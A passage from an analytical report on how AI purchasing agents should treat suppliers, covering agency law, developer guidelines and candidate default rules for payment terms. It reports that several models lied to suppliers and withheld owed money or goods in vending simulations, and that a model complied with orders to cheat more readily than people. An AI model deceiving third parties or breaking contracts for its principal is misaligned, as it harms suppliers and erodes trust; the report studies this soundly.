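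The vending results give some reason to expect that AI purchasing agents might pay suppliers late. Several models kept money or goods they owed when nobody enforced the debt, and nobody enforces interest on a late payment if the supplier never claims it. But the agents in the simulation were told to pursue profit in unusually stark terms and had nobody to consult. Real deployments can be much more constrained. Walmart's negotiating chatbot, for example, worked within limits the company had set.

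Long payment terms are a separate problem because an agent can obtain them without any of the misconduct that Andon Labs looks for. An honest agent could tell 1,000 small suppliers that its firm wants 90 days to pay and will buy elsewhere if they refuse. This could cost the suppliers far more than an invented soda price, yet the agent would still get a perfect score on a test that counts only lies.

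A better test would give an agent a target for its cash balance and a few hundred simulated suppliers, some large and some with five employees. The researchers could tell some agents nothing about due dates and others to pay on time, and vary whether suppliers claim interest on late payments. They would then record how much of each supplier's wait came from the agreed terms and how much from late payment, and whether the agent told the truth about the reason for any delay. If some small suppliers urgently needed cash and could say so by email, the test would also show whether the agent paid them sooner or took this as a sign that they would accept worse terms.

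## What do law and published AI guidelines already say an agent owes a supplier?

A purchasing manager who negotiates payment terms for a firm is legally its agent. Agency law has long dealt with agents whose instructions don't cover everything. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses the definition in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative summary of the American rules, under which an agent acts "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control". English law is broadly similar.

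### What a human agent owes the firm

The agent's main duty is loyalty, which means acting for the principal's benefit in everything the job involves. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent sent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 who finds them for $9,000. The agent can't bill the principal for $10,000 and keep the difference.

Loyalty also means an agent can't be generous with the firm's money without the firm's knowledge. A manager who thinks 90-day terms are unfair to a small builder can tell the firm so, or resign, but can't secretly agree to 30 days.

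An agent's duty to its principal has limits. The agent has to obey only lawful instructions and, as Riedl and Desai write, the principal's authority "never supersedes the law". Loyalty mainly concerns whose benefit the agent works for. It doesn't oblige a manager to take every pound a weak supplier could give up.

When instructions have gaps, the agent has implied authority to do what it "reasonably understands" the principal to want. Someone told to send a document overnight may choose the courier. A manager told to improve the cash position can reasonably assume that the firm wants her to ask suppliers for longer payment terms. She has much less reason to assume that it wants her to break contracts it has already signed. But implied authority follows a firm's habits, including bad ones, so a manager whose firm has always paid a month late could reasonably read the instruction as permission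 to pay late.

### What protects the supplier

The manager owes the supplier no loyalty, but an agreement she makes within her authority binds the firm. If she agrees to 30-day terms, the firm owes the money on day 30. Even if the firm had privately told her to insist on 60 days, it is usually still bound if it let her appear free to agree to 30.

An agent is also personally liable for certain wrongs, even when acting on orders. In 2002 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held a managing director liable for deceit he had committed on his company's behalf.

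This gives a supplier little help with late payment. An employee who in good faith causes the firm to break its contract normally owes the supplier nothing, so the supplier can sue only the firm. But an employee who lies by inventing a dispute may be liable for deceit, and may also commit a crime. Under the UK's Fraud Act 2006, fraud includes a dishonest false statement made to keep money, even temporarily.

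Suppose a firm asks a clerk to invent a fault to hold up a £100,000 invoice for 40 days. At a 5% cost of funds, the delay is worth about £550 to the firm. The clerk would get none of that and would risk a lawsuit and a criminal record, so most clerks would refuse.

### Why software breaks part of this scheme

A firm keeps most of its own responsibility when software replaces a manager. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

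Riedl and Desai point out that software agents can't face the financial and even criminal penalties that can deter human agents. In one of their examples, an agent with a $100 limit spends $150 and may have to repay the $50, but software has no money to repay it with. Kolt argues more generally that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all work poorly on agents that act at great speed and scale and make decisions people can't interpret.

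If a purchasing agent lies to a supplier, the supplier might be unable to prove fraud against anybody. Deceit and fraud normally require a person who knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. If a treasurer asks for more cash and a language model invents a delivery fault, the treasurer may know nothing about it. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute over automated cryptocurrency trades, Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known. That made sense for a program that followed fixed rules, but nobody programs a language model's particular lies. The supplier could still sue the firm for the unpaid invoice and interest.

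Riedl and Desai also describe two problems that computer scientists have neglected. The first is that an AI agent may serve the company that provides it instead of the user. For example, a vendor paid for each completed negotiation gains when its agent closes deals quickly, whether or not they are good for the buyer. The second is disclosure of the principal, the firm the agent is buying for. A supplier needs to know who the principal is because it is extending credit to that firm and can't judge the risk from the name of a purchasing platform alone.

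### Section 172 and the firm's real wishes

Section 172 of the UK Companies Act 2006 requires a director of the buying firm to act in the way she believes, in good faith, is most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders. In doing so, she must have regard to matters including the long-term consequences of a decision, the company's reputation for high standards of business conduct, and "the need to foster the company's business relationships with suppliers".

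This duty requires directors to consider suppliers' interests, but it gives suppliers no claim of their own, even if the board forgot about them. Directors owe the duty to the company, so only the company, or someone acting on its behalf, can enforce it. Shareholders can sometimes do this with a court's permission. The duty also doesn't set how much weight suppliers' interests must get, so a board that honestly discusses the harm and still chooses 90-day terms has probably complied.

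Under the section, supplier relationships matter mainly for what they contribute to the company. The maker of an irreplaceable part therefore gets more protection than a cleaning firm, much as it would from an agent that maximizes yearly profit.

But section 172 is useful evidence of what a firm wants when its instructions are vague. Earlier in this report, an agent with a quarterly cash target accepted a price rise that left its firm £19,700 a year worse off. No director could defend that as promoting the company's long-term success. An agent told to improve the cash position should therefore assume that the board cares about next year's prices, the firm's reputation and its suppliers' survival, unless someone with authority tells it otherwise.

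This inference is limited because section 172 places the duty on directors, not on a treasurer or a piece of software, and leaves the decision with the board. An agent would be wrong to treat the section as permission to overrule a payment policy that the directors had considered and approved.

When a buyer is insolvent or close to it, however, its directors must consider the interests of its creditors, including unpaid suppliers, as the UK Supreme Court held in *BTI v Sequana* (2022). The worse the company's position, the more weight those interests carry. Firms in that state also have the strongest reason to delay payment. The directors still owe this duty to the company, so a liquidator would normally bring the claim. They must also consider creditors as a group, and paying one supplier late may keep the business running long enough to pay the others.

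### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

AI companies have published guidelines on how models should behave, which can be compared using three example requests. A buying firm might tell its agent to seek 90-day terms, to pay an approved invoice late, or to invent a dispute to delay payment.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models. It lists Claude's principals as Anthropic itself, the businesses that build products on the model (operators), and the users of those products. If a vendor built a purchasing agent on Claude, the vendor would be the operator and the buying firm's staff would be the users. The supplier would be neither, so if it wrote "pay this today", Claude should treat the message as information and not as an order.

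Anthropic says that in a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other party without representing that party's interests. A human agent is in nearly the same position, except that agency law has no general rule that agents must be considerate.

Honesty is the firmest obligation. Anthropic wants Claude basically never to lie to or actively deceive anyone it deals with, including through statements that are technically true but misleading. Honesty is not formally one of the constitution's absolute prohibitions, but Anthropic describes it as close to one. Claude may keep its principal's secrets, so it can decline to tell the supplier the shortest payment term the buying firm would accept.

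Anthropic's constitution treats harm more flexibly. Claude should consider how likely and how serious a harm is, how many people it would affect and whether Claude would directly cause it. It should hold actions nobody asked for to a higher standard than actions it was told to take. The constitution also includes not harming or deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf among the habits of a conscientious professional.

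Within these limits, business customers can restrict what Claude does and give it instructions without explaining them. Claude should generally follow an instruction if it plausibly has a legitimate business reason, but should give the customer less benefit of the doubt the more harm the instruction could do.

On this reading, Claude would ask for 90-day terms if the firm told it to, because buyers have ordinary business reasons for wanting them. It should not falsely claim that a competitor had accepted 90 days. It should refuse to invent a dispute, whatever the firm instructs.

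Late payment is the hard case. The constitution doesn't specifically address overdue debts, but it holds Claude to a higher standard for actions it wasn't told to take, so Claude probably shouldn't pay late on its own initiative. If a firm short of cash told it to pay one invoice a week late, Claude might well comply after pointing out the breach. An order to pay every small supplier late because small suppliers don't sue would be much harder to reconcile with the rule about harming third parties.

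Models don't always follow published guidelines. Several Claude models lied to suppliers in Andon Labs' simulations, including models released after this text.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values. The foundation is faithfulness to what people intend, and the other four are avoiding harm, being honest and transparent, supporting people's agency and acting with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

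The values in OpenAI's Model Spec most relevant to a supplier are care and minimizing harm. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following professional norms. OpenAI's earlier *Model Spec* (2025) already had the goal of preventing serious harm "to users or others".

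OpenAI's rulebook for its AI still puts the company's own rules first, then the developer's instructions and then the user's. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers and users can change most of the rules, with firm limits where people need protection. It therefore matters to a supplier which rules a buying firm can switch off.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the rules nobody outside OpenAI can override now put more emphasis on not violating applicable laws, but that OpenAI moved the rule on controlling side effects down to the level that users can override. Harm to a supplier is a typical side effect of a cash target, so a firm could explicitly tell its agent to disregard that harm, unless one of the rules the firm can't override applies.

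OpenAI's guidelines would clearly allow a request for 90-day terms where such terms are lawful. The model could warn that some suppliers might fail or raise their prices, because OpenAI wants it to point out consequences the user may have overlooked. It should then leave the decision to the user. In the new text, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", which is a good description of an agent that secretly protects suppliers from its own firm.

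An agent should refuse to invent a dispute with a supplier. Doing so can amount to fraud, so the emphasis on applicable laws gives the agent a strong reason to refuse, even without a rule about honesty toward suppliers. The old rule against lying would have been a weaker basis because it dealt mainly with misleading the user.

It is again unclear whether a user can order the model to pay an invoice late. Late payment breaks a contract and triggers a right to interest, but people don't usually call a company a lawbreaker for paying a bill on day 40. The user could order the delay if "applicable laws" covers only crimes and regulations, but the model should refuse if the term includes contractual duties. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The late invoice would have been a useful example to include.

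Two other additions matter for large purchasing systems. A model should not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden act, so a negotiating agent barred from delaying payments can't have the accounts agent delay them. A model should also treat side effects as real, even when a task looks like a simulation, unless explicitly told otherwise.

OpenAI has a principled reason for not giving suppliers more protection. In March 2026, before the reorganization, OpenAI wrote that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. If it trained models to obey or refuse instructions based on its own view of the social good, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A model that refused all requests for 90-day terms would in effect let one AI company set payment policy for thousands of buyers. The argument is much weaker for lies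 and broken contracts, because a model that refuses to lie or help break a contract is applying rules that others made.

OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as Constantin reports.

### Microsoft's rules for customers

Microsoft's code of conduct for AI services sets rules for the customer rather than the model. A 2025 version prohibits uses that can inflict harm on "individuals, organizations, or society", including through applications that act autonomously. A supplier is an organization, and 90-day payment terms can harm it. Read literally, the rule would ban a request for such terms, along with most hard bargaining and much ordinary competition. Microsoft is very unlikely to intend that, so the code gives little guidance on payment terms.

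Microsoft AI is also drafting rules for its own models. Its 37-page draft, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, focuses on keeping people in control of very capable AI. The code is meant to guide models from 2027, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*.

### Should agents refuse to break the law?

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose replacing the missing personal deterrent with a design requirement. An agent would be loyal to its principal but refuse to break the law on the principal's behalf. They suggest placing legal duties directly on AI agents, which would not require giving them legal rights. Developers would not have to translate statutes into code, because current models can read and reason about ordinary legal language.

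The paper's central claim is narrower than its title suggests. It concerns high-stakes settings such as government, and core parts of constitutional and criminal law. An invented dispute is close to that core because it may be fraud, but an overdue invoice is far from it, so applying the claim to purchasing agents takes a separate argument.

The most obvious objection is that the law is often unclear. Even lawyers can't say exactly when a payment term of more than 60 days becomes "grossly unfair" under the UK's 1998 Act. An agent that refused every term over 60 days would turn down deals that a court might uphold. A fixed cap, such as the one in the Commercial Payments Bill, would make the agent's task much easier.

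The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes argued in 1897 that a duty to keep a contract means only that you must pay damages if you don't. On that view, a firm may choose to pay late and compensate the supplier, and an agent that refuses to pay late is stricter than the law. But the argument depends on the supplier being compensated, and small suppliers rarely claim interest. Even a successful claim doesn't always cover the cost of the delay.

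Mistaken refusals also harm the buyer. Suppose a buyer wants to raise 100 disputes, of which 95 are genuine and five are invented. An agent that blocks all five invented disputes but also a tenth of the genuine ones stops nine or ten honest complaints. The buyer then pays for damaged goods or has to bring in a person. So the agent would do better to ask for evidence of the fault than to refuse outright.

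Some critics worry more about agents obeying bad laws than about agents making mistakes. If a government passed an oppressive law, millions of agents would be ready to comply, while human employees might comply slowly. This is a serious objection to having agents follow all laws in all countries, but a weak one to having them pay a plumber on the agreed day.

Competition between vendors may be the biggest practical obstacle to agents that refuse to pay late. A firm that wants to delay payment can switch to a vendor whose agent allows it. A legal requirement on all vendors would prevent this, although a firm could still pay late by making the payments itself.

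### Which payment decisions are settled

The table assumes a UK buyer under current law and a model that follows its developer's guidelines.

| Decision | Answer | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Invent a fault or a competing offer | Settled: no | Law on deceit and fraud; Anthropic's honesty rule; OpenAI's emphasis on applicable laws |
| Keep the firm's shortest acceptable term secret | Settled: yes | Loyalty; Anthropic lets Claude keep secrets |
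| Secretly give a supplier better terms than the firm allows | Settled: no | Loyalty; OpenAI's chain of command |
| Seek 90-day terms on the firm's instruction | Mostly settled: yes | Lawful unless "grossly unfair"; ordinary business reasons |
| Pay an approved invoice late without an instruction | Mostly settled: no | Implied authority; Anthropic's stricter standard for uninstructed acts |
| Pay an approved invoice late on the firm's order | Open | A breach of contract, but neither developer deals with it directly |
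| Seek 90-day terms when told only to improve cash | Open | Implied authority permits asking, but section 172 requires only that directors consider suppliers |
| Pay a struggling supplier early | Open | Depends on what the firm would want |

The decision that would cost suppliers the most, how long payment terms should be, is one of those left open. In the £1.2 million example, an honest and lawful move from 30-day to 90-day terms would cost the supplier £29,600 a year. Paying every invoice 30 days late would cost it £14,800, and inventing a 40-day dispute over one invoice in ten would cost it about £2,000.

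## Which supplier interests should an agent weigh when nobody has told it to?

A treasurer might tell a purchasing agent to improve the cash position and say nothing about suppliers. The agent still has to decide when to pay them, and what it does when its instructions don't settle the question is its default. The six defaults below were made up for comparison and are not any developer's guidelines. The second through fifth each add to the one before, and the sixth, the equal-weight rule, replaces them all.

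| Name | Rule |
|---|---|
| Law-only | Follow the firm's interest within the law |
| Promise | Also treat the firm's public payment promises as instructions |
| Punctuality | Also be honest, and pay undisputed invoices on the agreed date |
| Reporting | Also tell a person when an extension costs the supplier more than it saves the firm |
| Pause | Also stop and ask when a delay may put a small supplier out of business |
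| Equal-weight | Weigh everyone's interests equally |

Riedl and Desai come closest to the law-only rule, recommending that agents be trained to be loyal to the principal except when an action would violate the law. In the table, "the law" covers only criminal law and regulations, so an agent under the law-only rule may break a contract by paying late if its firm gains overall. If "the law" also covered contracts, the rule would already require the agent to pay on time.

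### Weighing an interest without representing it

An agent that weighs a supplier's interest counts the supplier's loss as one reason among others when it decides what to ask for or what to tell its firm. This is different from representing the supplier, which would mean arguing for a higher price and revealing the shortest payment term its own firm would accept. Anthropic's constitution for Claude similarly distinguishes principals, whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from those whose interests should carry weight, such as third parties.

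If an agent refuses to seek 90-day terms, it makes the decision for the firm. It can instead tell the treasurer what the terms would cost and let the firm decide. *AI for decision advice* favors AI that raises ethical considerations a person may have missed, though "not to apply pressure", and reports that leading models did this less than they should. It also warns that a model that does this can become annoying or push an agenda.

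Under the reporting and pause rules, the agent only provides information, although a pause also delays the decision until somebody answers. Under the equal-weight rule, the agent comes close to representing the supplier, because it values a pound to the supplier as much as a pound to the firm and so has no reason to resist a price rise.

### The six rules in the £1.2 million example

Suppose the supplier is on 30-day terms and will accept 90 if the agent insists.

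| Rule | What the agent does | Yearly cost to the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Law-only | Gets 90-day terms, and pays 30 days late if the supplier is unlikely to claim interest | Up to £44,400 |
| Promise | Keeps 30-day terms if a promise covers this supplier, and otherwise does the same | None, or up to £44,400 |
| Punctuality | Gets 90-day terms honestly, unless a promise prevents it, and pays on day 90 | None, or £29,600 |
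| Reporting | Tells a person that 90-day terms would cost the supplier £29,600 and save the firm £9,900 | Depends on the answer |
| Pause | Also waits for an answer if the supplier might close | Depends on the answer |
| Equal-weight | Keeps 30-day terms or shortens them | None, and it may gain up to £14,800 |

The law-only rule gives this supplier little protection. According to the Enterprise Research Centre's *Late Payment* (2026), most small and medium-sized firms with valid interest claims don't pursue them.

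The promise rule works only if the firm has promised something specific. A Silver award under the Fair Payment Code counts as a promise by the firm that holds it. The code's general aim doesn't, though ICAEW's *The case for action on late payments* (2024) describes that aim as making payment within 30 days the preferred standard. A firm's promise can also conflict with its habits. In Designing Buildings' *Late payments to small businesses*, the chairman of the Federation of Small Businesses complains that Carillion had signed the old code while paying on terms of over 120 days. An agent that learned Carillion's wishes from past payments would have copied those terms, whereas an agent using the promise rule would have followed the code and told somebody about the conflict.

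The reporting rule can make the firm money. A buyer with enough power to get 90-day terms could probably get a 1.5% lower price instead. The lower price would be worth £18,000 a year to the firm, compared with £9,900 for the longer terms, and would cost the supplier £18,000 instead of £29,600. If the firm also needed the £197,000 in cash, it could borrow it at 5% and be £8,100 a year better off than with the 90-day terms. A treasurer who had asked only for cash might never have considered this option.

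But the rule as stated would produce too many reports. An extension costs the supplier more than it saves the firm whenever the supplier's cost of funds is higher, no matter how small the account or how short the delay. Most small suppliers do have a higher cost of funds, so an agent negotiating with 1,000 of them could send nearly 1,000 reports, and nobody would read them. One report for the whole campaign, with the largest losses listed first, would work better. For 1,000 suppliers like this one, it would show that 90-day terms cost them £29.6 million a year and save the firm £9.9 million.

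False alarms are also a problem for the pause rule. Suppose that longer terms would close 35 of the 1,000 suppliers within a year, in line with the rough UK estimate. Suppose also that the agent's warning signs flag 28 of those 35 and 97 of the other 965. The agent then asks about 125 suppliers, and more than three-quarters of the questions are false alarms. Waiting a week for answers costs the firm about £24,000. If the firm then leaves all 125 on 30-day terms, it gives up £1.2 million a year, or about £44,000 for each closure it prevents. Firms would differ on whether to pay that, which is a good reason for the agent to ask.

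### Five hard cases

The table shows how the rules apply to cases that differ from the main example.

| Case | Law-only, promise and punctuality rules | Reporting rule | Pause rule | Equal-weight rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer is near failure | Seek longer terms, within any promise | Reports only if it counts the risk that the buyer never pays | Asks about the most exposed suppliers | Takes credit from those that can best afford to give it |
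| The supplier is small but has plenty of cash | Seek longer terms, unless a promise covers it | No report | No question | Seeks longer terms |
| The supplier's agent exaggerates hardship | Ignore the claim | Passes it on as unverified | Asks for evidence and tells a person | Pays sooner |
| The firm orders 90-day terms | Obey, after pointing out any broken promise | Obeys after one report | Obeys after one question | Obeys, or is no longer a default |
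| Faster payment to one firm displaces another | Don't pay early | Counts only the supplier it deals with | Asks only about that supplier | Tries to count the displaced firm |

If a buyer near failure can raise cash only at 40% interest, an extra 60 days to pay is worth £78,900 a year to it, far more than the £29,600 it costs the supplier to finance the delay. On these figures, a supplier that gives more time is doing something useful. The accountancy body ACCA describes trade credit as liquidity insurance that firms provide to each other.

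However, the supplier may never get its money. The extension adds £197,000 to what the supplier would lose if the buyer failed, so each percentage point of yearly failure risk adds about £2,000 to its expected cost if it recovers nothing. At a 25% risk, that expected cost is as large as the buyer's gain. The reporting rule has to include this risk, because otherwise the agent would treat a buyer's desperation as a reason to take more credit from its suppliers.

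An honest agent may keep its firm's financial troubles confidential, but it can't assure a supplier that the money is safe. If the firm can't pay everyone on time, a person has to decide who waits. Directors of a firm close to insolvency must consider its creditors as a group, so the agent shouldn't just pay whoever complains most.

**A small supplier with plenty of cash.** Suppose the supplier is a design studio with a large bank deposit that earns 3%. Waiting 60 more days costs it £5,900 a year and saves the buyer £9,900, so a price rise of between 0.5% and 0.8% would leave both better off. Number of employees is a poor guide to who needs the money. ACCA's *Ending late payment* likewise finds no straightforward link between a business's size and late payment, although smaller businesses suffer most from it. If the firm had promised 30-day payment to all small suppliers, the promise rule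 would still keep the studio on 30 days, a drawback the firm accepted when it made a simple promise.

A supplier's agent can easily exaggerate hardship. Under the equal-weight rule, any supplier whose cost of funds appears to exceed 5% gets paid sooner, so a supplier's agent would soon start claiming 40%. Li and Shi connect giving in to such pressure with sycophancy, a habit models pick up in training from human feedback. A sycophantic model defers to whoever is speaking to it, which in a negotiation is the supplier.

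The agent can test a supplier's claim to be short of cash by offering earlier payment at a discount. For a supplier on 90-day terms, a 1.5% discount for payment on day 30 costs a little over 9% a year, so a supplier that borrows at 15% should accept and one that borrows at 6% should decline. But a supplier that really is short of cash would pay £18,000 a year to prove it. The pause rule allows a cheaper test, in which the agent asks for a letter from the bank or the date of the next payroll and passes it on to a person.

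That evidence also shows the buyer which suppliers can't afford to walk away. If a supplier admits it can't meet its payroll, the agent should not then make it a tougher offer. The agent should therefore use the evidence only to decide whether to involve a person. The firm has to agree to this limit in advance, because without it an agent could reasonably think that loyalty required it to use everything it knew.

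**An explicit order for 90-day terms.** An explicit instruction overrides the default. Under the reporting and pause rules, the agent says once what the order would cost and which suppliers look most at risk, then carries it out. If the treasurer has already seen those figures, the agent doesn't need to repeat them. Anthropic gives a similar example from programming: Claude may object to the way a user wants a bug fixed but should still try to fix it that way.

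An order to seek 90-day terms covers only the length of the terms, so it doesn't authorize the agent to pay on day 120 or to invent a competitor that has already accepted 90 days. An agent that refused the order because it weighs everyone's interests equally would be imposing a limit on the firm, which needs a much stronger justification than a default for when the firm has given no instruction.

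Paying one supplier faster can hurt another firm. Suppose the buyer sets aside £100,000 to pay suppliers early and two of them each want all of it. Whichever one the agent picks, the other waits, and the supplier with better software will probably ask first. The supplier that gets the money may also hire workers away from a neighboring business, much as some of the new jobs under QuickPay came at other employers' expense.

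The equal-weight rule would require the agent to count the neighbor's loss, but the agent has no data on the neighbor. People also disagree about whether such losses are a moral problem. According to *The Moral Status of Pecuniary Externalities*, philosophers gave little attention to harms caused by price changes until 2022, when Richard Endörfer and Hayden Wilkinson separately argued that they are in some sense morally problematic. The other five rules leave the neighbor out. Leaving the neighbor out is easy to defend when the agent is only paying what its firm owes, since the neighbor has no claim to the money, but harder when the firm pays early as a favor.

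### The case for restraint

Critics of agents that weigh suppliers' interests can start from whose money it is:

1. The cash belongs to the buying firm.
2. An agent may give up its principal's money only with the principal's permission.
3. Silence about suppliers is not permission.
4. An agent that has heard nothing about suppliers should therefore not give up money for their benefit.

Riedl and Desai illustrate the problem with an agent that has to buy a phonograph for under $500. It finds two identical ones, the more expensive of which comes from a seller that has committed to ending animal cruelty. The agent picks that one because its training favored such values, so the buyer pays extra for a cause the agent's developer chose.

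The cost to the buyer is a convincing argument against the equal-weight rule. Moving the supplier in the £1.2 million example from 30-day terms to payment on delivery would save the supplier £14,800 a year and cost the buyer £4,900, so an agent following the rule would make the change without being asked. Across 1,000 such suppliers, the buyer would lose £4.9 million a year and hold about £99 million less cash.

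The argument is much weaker against the other rules. A firm that pays on the agreed date gives up nothing it was entitled to keep. A report takes a few minutes, and a week's pause over one supplier costs about £190. An agent with no instructions about suppliers also isn't authorized to drive one out of business, although a treasurer who asks for more cash has authorized some pressure on them.

Better models won't remove the need to ask. Shahidi and colleagues write that an agent may not know what its principal wants because it misunderstands the instructions or because the principal can't put every preference into words. They expect misunderstandings to become rarer as models improve, but the second problem may persist. A treasurer who has never thought about small builders has no preference about them for a better model to infer. *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, a 2026 survey, lists the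 unclear scope of an AI agent's authority among the problems that have led some legal scholars to want changes to agency law.

One argument for an agent to consider only its own firm's interests is that it knows them better than the supplier's. To weigh a supplier's loss, the agent needs to estimate the supplier's cost of funds and know about its cash and other customers. It rarely has this information, and the supplier has reasons both to hide it and to exaggerate it. An agent that acts on bad guesses may favor firms that need no help.

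Ignorance of a supplier's finances matters more for some rules than for others. To pay on time, the agent needs to know only the date in the contract and whether the firm has approved the invoice. For the reporting rule, a rough estimate of the supplier's cost of funds is often enough. If that cost could be anything from 6.18% to 40%, the 60-day extension costs the supplier between £12,200 and £78,900 a year, and even the lowest figure is more than the £9,900 that the buyer saves. The extension costs the supplier less than the buyer saves mainly when the supplier has spare cash. An agent that pursues only its own firm's profit also has to guess how suppliers will react to longer terms, and nobody thinks this uncertainty should stop it from negotiating.

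Missing information weakens the pause rule most, because the risk that a firm will close depends on its bank balance and its owner's savings, which a customer rarely sees.

**Firms will choose more obedient products.** The commercial argument is that a firm short of cash will choose an agent that gets it more cash, and that somebody will sell it one. If so, a careful developer loses customers and the suppliers are no better off. Shahidi and colleagues expect principals to want "capable, knowledgeable, and faithful agents", and they point out that sellers can copy software at no cost, so a popular obedient agent would never be in short supply.

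How much this matters depends on what the default costs the buyer. An agent that refused all long terms would cost a firm with 1,000 suppliers like the one in the example £9.9 million a year, easily enough to cover the cost of switching vendors. A report costs almost nothing and sometimes reveals a better deal. Honesty needn't reduce profits either, since the best performer in Andon Labs' vending tests never lied. Competition is therefore much more likely to rule out generous defaults than informative ones. A buyer that wants no record of what it knew about its suppliers' losses might still avoid an agent that writes reports, and only a rule that applied to all vendors would change that.

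### The case for weighing suppliers

The philosopher Joseph Heath developed the market failures approach to explain why businesses may do things for profit that would be wrong in ordinary life, and where that permission ends. It starts from the economic idea that, under demanding conditions including full information and no market power, people and firms pursuing their own gain reach a Pareto-efficient outcome, in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Heath therefore allows managers to compete hard, but not to profit from the ways real markets fall short of those conditions. He bases the rules of business on efficiency, not on rights or fairness, according to *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

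Applied to payment terms, the argument could go like this, with the last two steps an inference from Heath's view and not part of it:

1. Hard bargaining is acceptable because competition makes trade efficient.
2. If a market fails, a firm that profits from the failure does not have this excuse.
3. When a supplier accepts 90-day terms because no bank will lend to it and it can't risk losing the customer, the buyer is profiting from rationed credit and market power.
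4. The buyer should therefore not use those failures to get longer terms, and its agent should not assume that it wants to.

The third step is the easiest to dispute. The two firms together lose £19,700 a year, which suggests that something has gone wrong, because a different deal could leave both better off. The Institute of Business Ethics' *Supply Chain and Payment Practices* (2013) says that slow payment becomes an ethical matter when suppliers are too afraid of losing the business to bargain. But the agent seldom knows why a supplier agreed. It may have accepted 90 days because it has cheap credit and wants the order. The argument is clearer when the buyer invents a dispute, because the buyer is then exploiting its position as the only party to have inspected the goods.

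Endörfer and Larue (2024), in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, argue that Heath's approach allows too much harm. In their example, red apples go out of fashion, and a grower with no savings loses her only income and starves, while a rival who sells blue apples does well. No market has failed, so nothing is wrong under Heath's approach. Payment terms can produce a similar case. For a buyer with a 20% cost of funds, 60 extra days to pay are worth about £39,500 a year, more than they cost the supplier. The extension is efficient in that sense, and an agent following the reporting rule would say nothing, even if the supplier ran out of cash and closed. This is the best argument for adding the pause rule.

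Endörfer and Larue also object that the approach requires firms to act as if markets were perfect without giving them perfect information. They think Heath's fallback, that deals should at least benefit both sides, is too weak. A supplier that takes 90-day terms to keep its biggest customer benefits compared with losing that customer. They would allow mutually beneficial deals as long as firms don't discriminate on grounds such as race or sex, and don't exploit market failures that foreseeably cause significant harm. An agent that stops when it foresees a closure would come close to following that rule.

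A skeptic could accept all of this and still say that the duty belongs to the firm's managers, not its software. Some duties, such as not deceiving people, bind a firm whatever its owners prefer, and anyone who acts for the firm has to respect them. Others, such as giving to charity, leave the owners a choice that an agent shouldn't make for them. People can reasonably disagree about whether restraint over payment terms is more like honesty or charity. The agent can tell a manager about the supplier's loss without settling that question.

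In a firm without purchasing agents, an order to hold back payments passes through people. Some of them know the suppliers, and occasionally one objects or quietly pays a struggling builder first. If software replaces these people and only follows instructions, the firm loses a check that nobody designed. On this argument, the agent's default behavior should restore some of that check.

The best evidence for this concerns dishonesty. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports experiments by Köbis and colleagues in which people and language models received the same instructions. When told to cheat fully in reporting die rolls, 42% of people complied, compared with 93% for GPT-4. In a tax game, the figures were 26% for people and 61% for the model. Newer models may refuse more often.

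The experiments support the punctuality rule's honesty requirement. They provide much less evidence against asking for 90-day terms, because few clerks would have refused to do that. Clerks also didn't always use their discretion well. The clerk who paid a struggling builder first may have been helping a friend with the firm's money, without telling anyone. Telling the manager that a supplier was in trouble is the part of the clerks' practice worth keeping, and the reporting and pause rules reproduce it openly.

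In *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant*, the research organization Forethought argues more broadly that AI should sometimes act for people other than its user. One of its examples is a contractor who reports a safety flaw that nobody asked about. But Forethought wants such tendencies to be uncontroversial, open to inspection and lower in priority than honesty and obedience to the law. It also prefers simple habits for particular situations to broad goals, partly because an AI with a goal for society might seek power to achieve it. By those standards, an agent's default should be to tell a person when a supplier may close, rather than to maximize everyone's welfare.

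A clerk's habits affect a few dozen suppliers, but thousands of firms may run their purchasing on the same model. If they all keep its default, it works like a rule for the whole market. Forethought's *AI character is a big deal* compares AI companies to somebody in charge of hiring the entire future workforce. If a single model got buyers 60 more days to pay for £10 billion of yearly purchases from suppliers like the one in the example, the suppliers would lose about £247 million a year and the buyers would gain £82 million.

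Liang and Xu show that a model can favor one side of a negotiation even when nobody intends it to. They had models from the same company bargain with each other under identical instructions, which didn't tell them to favor either side. The buyer got an average of 40% of the joint gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. When models from two different companies bargained, swapping their roles moved the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. The negotiations covered quantity and price, and a new release could change the pattern, so the figures don't predict how any model would handle payment dates.

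Scale is also a reason for developers to be careful. A developer that sets a default for thousands of firms has great influence over payment terms, though no supplier or buyer elected it, and any mistake in the default would affect all of those firms. For example, if every agent gave shorter terms to suppliers with fewer than 50 employees, a supplier with 55 would lose out, and buyers with cash targets might move orders to large suppliers, as the Chilean retailer did.

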